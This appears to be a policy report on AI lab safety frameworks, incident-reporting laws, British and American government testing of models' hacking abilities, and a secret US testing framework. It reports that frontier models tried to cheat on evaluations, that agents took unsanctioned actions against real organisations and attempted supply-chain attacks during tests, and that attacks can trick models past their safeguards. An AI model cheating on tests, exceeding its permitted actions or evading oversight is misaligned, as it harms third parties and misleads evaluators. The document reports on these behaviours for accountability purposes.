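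Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents, but a company may do more or less than its document promises. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered a wider range of evidence, including the companies' answers to a survey. The table compares the two reviews for five leading developers.

| Company | Governance score from Stelling and colleagues | Institute's grade for the framework | How far the company has carried it out, according to the institute |
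|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B− | Most measures fully in place |
| OpenAI | 35% | C+ | In progress |
| xAI | 16% | D | In progress |
| Meta | 15% | C− | Most measures fully in place |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C | In progress |

The last column depends at least partly on what the companies report about themselves, so it resembles self-attestation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that no standardised external audits check whether companies follow their frameworks, and calls the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain.

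A few outside checks exist. Anthropic's framework provided for a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether those procedures had made its models safer. The same limit weakened the audits of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and which examined the risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

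The institute's reviewers found gaps in testing even at the strongest companies. They thought almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, partly because some developers pay their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of the model under review "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company explained how its outside tests related to internal use, so the others may have done the same or worse without disclosing it.

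### How companies loosened their frameworks

Between April 2025 and February 2026, four companies changed their frameworks in ways that critics saw as a retreat.

| Company | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Other developers' behaviour could change the overall risk |
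| xAI, August 2025 | It dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and "may" notify the police where it had promised to do so immediately | No clear justification, according to Stelling and colleagues |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | It replaced some specific danger thresholds with vaguer ones and stopped naming the internal councils that oversee the framework | No clear justification, according to Stelling and colleagues |
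| Anthropic, February 2026 | It removed its commitment to pause even if rivals carried on | Pausing alone made little sense while competitors raced ahead |

OpenAI said that before making an adjustment under its new clause, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

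One threshold in Google DeepMind's earlier framework was AI that substantially sped up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates", which makes it harder for an outsider to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. It also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can simplify its public documents while strengthening its internal practices. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened unless the company publishes its reasons for the changes.

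Anthropic's change drew the most attention because its pledge had been the most demanding. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Oxford research centre GovAI, the company had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause even if other developers did not.

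An Anthropic executive explained that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic (2026) said the new version of its policy would reinforce what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on published risk reports, a safety roadmap and reviews by outsiders, which could make the company easier to check even though it has promised less.

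The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises worthless. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their commitments to pause.

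The pledge had been less firm than many people assumed. In an earlier version of its policy, which Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic already said that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk.

That reasoning may be sound for one company, but it can weaken the whole industry's standards. Suppose three companies each promise to keep a costly safeguard unless a rival drops it. If one drops it, the other two may follow, and all three can say they kept their word. Dave Frymier also doubted NIST's framework because of competitive pressure.

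The Seoul commitment not to build or release a model that is too dangerous has no exception for competition. A company that will pause only if its rivals do therefore promises less than it agreed to in Seoul. Anthropic did at least explain its change publicly, as required. xAI and Google DeepMind did not clearly do so, according to Stelling and colleagues.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option to slow or pause AI development. But the institute notes that neither would do so first, and that a pause would depend on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms others could verify. The companies have not defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

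### Which promises became law

The White House commitments were meant to last only until regulations covered the same issues, and some now do. GovAI says company frameworks provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, which the Seoul signers had only promised to do. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The fines give these frameworks legal force, but they could also encourage companies to write vaguer ones, since a promise to notify the police "immediately" is easier to break than a statement that the company "may" notify them. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

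The European Union combines a law with a voluntary code. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had legal obligations since August 2025. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the act.

| Position on the EU code by June 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
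| Signed | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral, OpenAI |
| Signed only the chapter on safety and security | xAI |
| Declined | Meta |
| No public position | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai |

Whether a company signed the code is a poor guide to how it otherwise behaves. Meta declined to sign but rose from sixth to fourth place in the institute's ranking, while Mistral signed and came last. Mistral may have given the AI Office a framework that it has not published, since a company can comply with the code without publishing its framework.

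New documents are the clearest sign that the laws have changed behaviour. In February 2026 Anthropic produced a compliance framework covering SB 53 and the AI Act. On 28 May OpenAI (2026) published its own, explaining how its practices fit the Californian law and the European code. The institute also observed that five developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

It is less clear that the companies changed their practices. OpenAI said its existing policy remained the foundation of its approach and included internal measures that went beyond what the law required. If so, the new document mostly describes in legal terms what the company was already doing. OpenAI limits the framework's risk assessments to models it has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. Four of the companies loosened their own policies while these laws were taking shape, so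 legal pressure did not stop them from promising less where the law allowed it.

### When companies must report an incident

The new rules limit how long a company can wait before reporting that something has gone wrong. The voluntary White House and Seoul commitments encouraged companies to share information but set no time limit.

| Rule | Deadline for a serious incident | If lives are in imminent danger |
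|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after the developer discovers it | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that it happened | 24 hours |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Covered by the same range |

Signers of the European code must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

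Before these rules, companies mostly chose what to disclose. OpenAI published nine reports between February 2024 and February 2026 on how it had stopped people from misusing its models, and Anthropic published three in 2025. These reports are useful, but they mainly describe other people's wrongdoing that the company caught. A company has less reason to publicise incidents in which its own model misbehaved.

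Companies also differ in how they have prepared to report incidents. Anthropic's compliance framework puts a designated person in charge of each incident and refers to the legal deadlines. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body, though California's deadline applies regardless of a company's own policy.

The American laws define a serious incident narrowly. Stolen or altered model weights and loss of control over a model count only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

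Suppose an AI agent enters another organisation's computer system without permission and changes some records, but nobody is hurt. Neither American law would require a report unless the agent also deceived its developer in that way or the intrusion was part of a catastrophe. The affected organisation might learn of the intrusion only if it noticed the changes or the developer chose to tell it.

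## How governments test AI models for hacking ability by agreement with developers

Several developers of frontier models let the British and American governments test how well those models can hack, although neither country has a law requiring it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs the tests in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, runs them in the United States. These tests examine the model itself, unlike reviews of companies' safety frameworks.

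### How a test works

First, the developer gives the testers access to a model, often before its release. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to CAISI. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. With them in place, testers could not tell whether a model that refused to attack a system was capable of doing so.

The testers then set isolated tasks that each measure a narrow skill. A model might receive a website with a security flaw and have to use the flaw to find a hidden string of text, called a flag. AISI has 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover areas such as cryptography, websites and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program works without seeing its original code.

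A real attack combines many of these skills, so the testers also build simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, in which the model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to complete them.

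The model works through software that lets it run commands and read the results. Testers also limit its use of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute (AISI) allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a range, but only 2.5 million for each isolated task when it compares models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest isolated tasks on every attempt under the lower limit. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

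Testers score isolated tasks by the share of attempts in which the model finds the flag. For ranges, they report the number of complete attacks and the average number of steps completed. The average distinguishes a model that stops at step 5 from one that stops at step 30, although neither finishes the attack.

Testers also have to check how the model reached its answer, because a model that finds a flag through a mistake in the test may lack the skill the task was meant to measure. AISI found that all five frontier models in one study tried to cheat, using shortcuts or actions that the rules prohibited, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

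Finally, the testers share their findings with the developer, which decides what to do about them. The testers may also publish some of the results, sometimes after the model's release.

### What three successes in ten attempts can show

When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the true success rate very precisely. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 7% to 65%.

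Suppose the true rate is exactly 30% and one attempt does not affect the next. The chance that the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.30)^10 = 1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97, or 97%

The chance is much lower with fewer attempts.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at a true rate of 30% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 97% |

Suppose a government requires extra precautions for any model that "can complete the attack", and a model succeeds in 30% of attempts. A tester who made one attempt would have a 70% chance of missing this model, while one who made ten would have a 3% chance. If the rule instead required at least five successes in ten attempts, the same model would meet it about 15% of the time. A usable threshold therefore has to specify the number of attempts, the number of successes and the token budget for each attempt.

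The best threshold also depends on the attacker. A criminal who can keep trying needs only one success, so the 97% figure is the relevant one. If a failed attempt would alert the victim's security staff, the success rate on a single attempt matters more.

Small samples also make it hard to compare models. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. If the two versions were equally capable, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to complete, and this is better evidence of improvement.

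More attempts would reduce the uncertainty, but they take time and computing power. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a tool that keeps running a test until the results are stable, according to the institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

### Results for the strongest models

In AISI's April test, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on isolated expert-level tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. Digital Watch reported that in a later AISI comparison, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. Mythos Preview's two scores may differ because AISI used a different selection of tasks. The gap between the two models is too small to show which is better at hacking.

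The newest published results come from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no weak route planted for the model to find, and its security controls are stronger, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

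The table gives the complete attacks on all three ranges, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Range | Complete attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
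| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

GPT-6 Astra made a twelfth attempt, but an unrelated technical fault cut it short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

Successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed only 15.4 hours and $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours in the headline refer to its quickest attempt, which cost about $50.

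Some test conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real company's network. It had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the result does not show whether the models could avoid detection. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but in effect they started as an attacker already inside the network.

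Other conditions may have made the test harder. The models had no internet access, and the small network offered fewer ways in than most companies' networks do. AISI therefore describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". The results are strong evidence that the two Astra models can get through a well-protected network on their own when nobody is monitoring it, but not that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a company.

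CAISI's recent public results mostly concern Chinese models. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3. Their tests included ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how far a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. CAISI described the results as preliminary and based on a small set of tests. The testers disabled the system-level safeguards on the American models in the comparison.

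Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, where the final stage is running any code the model chooses on the target. It never reached that stage in 41 tasks involving the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The strongest comparison models reached it in an average of 20, TechInformed reported. Kimi K3 did complete The Last Ones at least once. AISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access, according to The Decoder. AISI had reached almost the same conclusion about Mythos Preview three months earlier.

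### What the agreements allow

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024, with CAISI's predecessor. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. AISI has separate arrangements with several of the same companies.

| Developer | Agreement with CAISI | Arrangement with AISI |
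|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024, since renegotiated | Voluntary collaboration |
| Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated | Voluntary collaboration |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Research partnership, expanded in December 2025 |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Partnership on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, May 2026 |
| xAI | May 2026 | None among AISI's published updates |
| Meta | Urged to sign in June 2026 | None among AISI's published updates |

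The American agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do joint research with the developers. They also support testing on classified systems, and specialists from other agencies can take part. CAISI's announcement mentions no minimum period of access, no duty for the developer to fix what the testers find and no government power to stop a release.

In June 2026 the White House publicly urged Meta to submit its models too (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Meta does not appear to have announced an agreement since.

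A separate executive order that month offered developers a voluntary framework under which the government could see the most capable models up to 30 days before release and test them against a classified benchmark, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials completed the framework in August.

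By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, but it appears to have published only a minority. Its detailed public reports include assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, on average across hacking, software engineering, science, reasoning and mathematics.

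A government can test a model without an agreement if anyone can download its weights. But without an agreement, it may have to wait until the weights are public, when the developer can no longer withdraw them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks on software, and noted that people who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

AISI publishes more about American models, including the attempts, success rates and token budgets behind many of its results. In late 2024, the two institutes also published the results of joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

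### Whether a test has changed a release

No published evidence shows that a government test by itself delayed or stopped a release. The closest case is GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested from 10 to 13 November 2026. On 17 November, OpenAI published the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks. OpenAI said it launched the model with tighter safeguards on risky security help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access.

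Given the order of events, the test could have influenced those precautions. But OpenAI had also rated the model "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its safety framework, so it had a reason to tighten the safeguards whatever AISI found. AISI said its results supported that rating. An outsider could not separate the two influences without knowing what safeguards OpenAI had planned before 10 November.

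Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release is even weaker evidence of government influence, because the company announced the restriction before AISI published its results. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could prepare. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 performed about as well on several benchmarks. AISI's tests supported Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable, but could not show whether the restriction was necessary.

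OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 even though it matched the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, where each succeeded in three of ten attempts. Differences in safeguards could justify different release decisions, but the developers made those decisions themselves. Neither agreement set a score at which a company had to withhold a model.

A test that doesn't delay a release can still warn people who need to protect their systems. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed that CAISI test models two or three weeks before general release and pass serious findings to CISA. They argued that CISA could then use an emergency fund to help public bodies and companies find and fix weaknesses. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra ended only four days before OpenAI published the system card, which would have left little time for such help.

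### What short access and missing safeguards leave out

Short access can also restrict a test. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break into Zero Energy, or 44% of a full four-day access window. Testers can run several attempts at once, but if they find a mistake in their setup, they may not have time to fix it and start again. AISI plans to fix the Zero Energy mistake in the next version by testing attackers outside the network separately from those who already have a foothold.

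The developer may also change the model after the testers receive it. The newer version of Mythos Preview performed better than the first, although both had the same name. A result for an early version may therefore not hold for the version that customers eventually use.

Tests without safeguards measure what a model can do, but the risk to the public also depends on how easily someone can get around the safeguards. OpenAI reported that, in its own tests of attempts to trick models into helping with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Even the higher rate could leave a risk if an attacker can rephrase a request many times, though other protections, such as monitoring accounts, might catch some of those attempts.

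AISI also tests safeguards. In February 2026 it described an automated method for getting past the best-defended systems. But the published Zero Energy results do not combine tests of hacking ability with tests of safeguards, so they cannot show how often a malicious customer could obtain the model's full hacking ability.

### Tests that models outgrow

AISI tracks progress by estimating how long human experts would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

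By that point AISI could no longer measure the strongest models accurately. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the 2.5 million token limit. The longest task would take a human expert 12 hours, so the test could not show whether the model's limit was 15 hours or 50. For most of the tasks, experts had also estimated the human completion times rather than timing people doing them.

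AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy to fix this problem, and expected it to remain difficult for some time. Both Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI can still use a range like this to show that a model has reached a certain level, but not to rank two models that pass every time or to measure how much further their abilities extend.

More realistic tests can also create risks. AISI disclosed that AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test in 2026. Its investigation examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. AISI has since strengthened the security of its test systems. Cutting test systems off from the internet makes such an incident less likely but also removes information and tools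 that a real attacker would have.

### Why developers take part

Developers could refuse, because the American government has no clear legal power to make them submit a model. Ball and Frazier examined three laws the president might use and found that none fitted well. The closest was the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry, but Ball and Frazier thought it a poor basis for forcing a company to hand over a model.

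They expected companies to take part mainly to protect themselves. If criminals used a new model to cause serious damage, its developer would find it hard to explain why it had skipped government testing. Cooperation could also make compulsory testing less likely. Pipeline operators had the same motive before 2021.

A good working relationship also has more immediate benefits for developers. Government specialists may find weaknesses that the company missed, and CAISI says its agreements lead developers to improve their products voluntarily. A public result from an outside tester can make a developer's claims more believable, as AISI's did for Mythos Preview. These benefits are greatest for companies that expect to look capable or careful, so the companies that sign may differ from those that don't.

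Relying on the same goodwill could discourage testers from publishing bad news, because a developer can withdraw access. Some evidence suggests that AISI has resisted this pressure. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI still gave AISI early access to GPT-6.2 Astra six weeks later. This one case doesn't show how a less cooperative company would react, or whether testers leave other criticisms out of their public reports.

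Ball and Frazier said that cooperation also depends on agencies protecting what they learn. A company might stop sharing models if officials leaked details of an unreleased product or an unfixed flaw. Governments therefore have a legitimate reason to keep some results secret, but secrecy makes it harder for customers and researchers to judge whether the tests are any good.

### Britain's plans for international principles

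Britain has so far only proposed common rules on AI for other countries to accept. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, UK Prime Minister's Office). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

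The independent checks could build on the work of an international network of testing institutes that includes AISI. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue outlining best practice for evaluations. Countries could compare their results more easily if they agreed on standard token budgets and numbers of attempts. But the network sets out methods for testers, so making developers hand over their models would require a separate commitment.

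Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In September, a parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated AI bill. AISI still needs developers' consent to access unreleased models.

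## The American voluntary testing framework of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the American government added a second way to test unreleased models, separate from CAISI's agreements with developers. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, invites companies to give the government early access to the models most capable of hacking. The order is public, but the framework that implements it is secret. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed officials, people in the industry and a lawsuit.

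### What the order provides

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a test of hacking ability and design the framework. The Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) lead the work. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

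The order calls the test a "classified benchmarking process". The director of the NSA decides which models reach the threshold to become a "covered frontier model". The NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House), the head of CISA and others, but the order gives none of them a veto. The order gives CAISI no role of its own, although the agencies must consult the Commerce Department through the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Gizmodo reported on a White House directive in June that limited CAISI.

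| Stage | What the order provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a model is covered | A developer can ask while the model is still under development | The threshold, which is classified |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners" | A minimum period, and what happens if the tests go badly |
| Early access for trusted partners | The developer and the government choose the partners together | Who decides if they disagree, and how long partners have the model before the public does |
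| Public release | No compulsory licence or approval | Whether the developer should wait for the government to finish testing |

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often count them back from its public release. If a developer planned to give a model to its partners on 31 March and to the public on 30 April, the government could have it from 1 March, 60 days before the public. If the developer skipped the partners and released the model directly to the public, the order would provide no date to count back from.

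The phrase "up to" also sets a maximum without guaranteeing the government any time. A developer that gave the government its model one day before giving it to partners would still comply with the order.

### How the order became narrower

The signed order gives the government up to 30 days. A May draft allowed up to 90, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off a signing ceremony that month at the last minute, reportedly after several prominent technology executives objected. He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

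Even 30 days would be long by current standards. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, enough time for two attempts, one after another, if each took as long as GPT-6 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy. Thirty days would allow 16 such attempts, and 90 days would allow 50. The cut from 90 days therefore matters less for measuring how well a model hacks than for later work, such as fixing the flaws the model finds.

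### How voluntary it is

The order bars using its testing provisions to create a compulsory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. When Trump signed the order, the White House wrote on social media, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," PBS reported. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the government's way of deciding which models qualify would be too vague.

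Breaking Defense (2026) instead reported that companies could not opt out of the NSA's part in the order. This is true in the limited sense that the order requires the NSA to build its test whether or not developers cooperate, and the agency can try the test on any model already on sale. But the order does not require developers to hand over unreleased models.

Developers may still find it hard to refuse. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the administration was shaping the industry through case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The government is also a customer. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that large technology companies were suggesting ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. A company that wants these contracts has a reason to cooperate even if the order sets no penalty for refusing.

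### What is known about the August framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Semafor reported that these companies and Meta had not seen the framework's details before officials presented it on 4 August. Both reports could be right if the companies had seen only an early version.

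That briefing took place at the White House on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, named OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies that reviewed the framework. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, also named Google, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia staff took part too.

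Attending a briefing does not commit a company to submitting its models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists those five companies and Meta as taking part in the process, but the government has not confirmed the list. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so its inclusion may mean only that it was at the briefing.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the framework's contents, based on people briefed at the meetings. A few official facts come from an index of records that the government produced in a lawsuit. The website Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises that index.

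| Point | What is known | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The document | Seven pages, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July | Official |
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks | Reported |
| Open models | Excluded, with a statement that the framework does not restrict them after release | Reported |
| Security during the review | Secure storage, limits on which employees can use the model, and detailed access logs | Reported |
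| Who reviews the model | Officials from several parts of the administration | Reported |
| Trusted partners | The government has cleared some for early access | Official |
| Names of the partners | Not public; foreign governments may or may not qualify | Unknown |
| The threshold for a covered model | Classified | Unknown |
| Which models the NSA has designated | Not public | Unknown |
| What a developer must do after a bad result | Not public | Unknown |

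The reported definition of a covered model excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. It is narrower than the order's definition, which depends only on hacking ability. The exclusion leaves a large gap because a developer cannot withdraw an open model after release. According to Mitchell, officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open models.

Axios also reported that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A company would therefore have to ask the government whether its model qualifies, and one that had never seen the framework might not know to ask.

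Officials encouraged developers to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. This makes the results more relevant to what the public gets, but leaves less time to retrain the model if the test reveals a problem. The developer could then delay the launch, add safeguards quickly or release the model anyway.

### Early objections to the secrecy

The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. When Axios asked about this in August, the White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". But Semafor reported that officials had told companies they would hold a public event that month to promote the framework.

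Some critics thought the secrecy would weaken the scheme. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (Fortune, 2026). People in the industry told Semafor that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, had the opposite worry and called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". The published order does not support that description, because it gives the government no power to block a release. But Thierer's concern is harder to dismiss while the framework is secret, since outsiders cannot check whether companies face consequences for refusing.

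The secrecy could also favour large companies. A start-up approaching the frontier would have to plan its launch without knowing how long a review takes or which security measures it needs, while its larger rivals could prepare for both. More than 25 organisations signed a letter objecting to the secrecy. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

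### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

The main challenge to the secrecy came from Protect Democracy, a non-profit that monitors the use of presidential power. It requested records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public obtain federal documents unless an exemption applies, and sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) names the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and a bureau of the Commerce Department.

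Allen (2026) set out the group's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. He supported rigorous testing but argued that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. He also wrote that the executive branch had no legal authority for the framework.

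The order's text supports the part about customers better than the part about releases, because it lets officials help choose who gets a covered model early but does not let them forbid its release. The government also needs little legal authority to make an offer that companies are free to decline. Allen's legal objection would be much stronger if companies could not refuse in practice, and the records might show whether they can.

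By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly". On 15 September the group narrowed its request to four subjects:

- the text of the framework
- the identities of the trusted partners
- the legal authority for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse
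- the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE.

The order had directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The clearinghouse was due by 2 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which ran to 60 pages.

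| Records withheld | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and confidential government deliberations |
| A draft of the executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Confidential government deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

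The government cited the draft order as the record that covers its legal authority. The index does not describe any entry as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused to release the information despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. In early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds for refusing, and the framework does not appear to have become public since.

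### How strong the case for secrecy is

In its October letter, the government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It said it had derived the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes.

The NSA has good reason to keep its benchmark secret. If it published the test tasks, developers could train models on them, and a high score would then be weak evidence of a model's ability. Detailed results could also help a criminal or foreign government decide which model to steal. Publishing a list of trusted partners carries a similar risk, because each partner may have access to a powerful model that the public cannot yet use.

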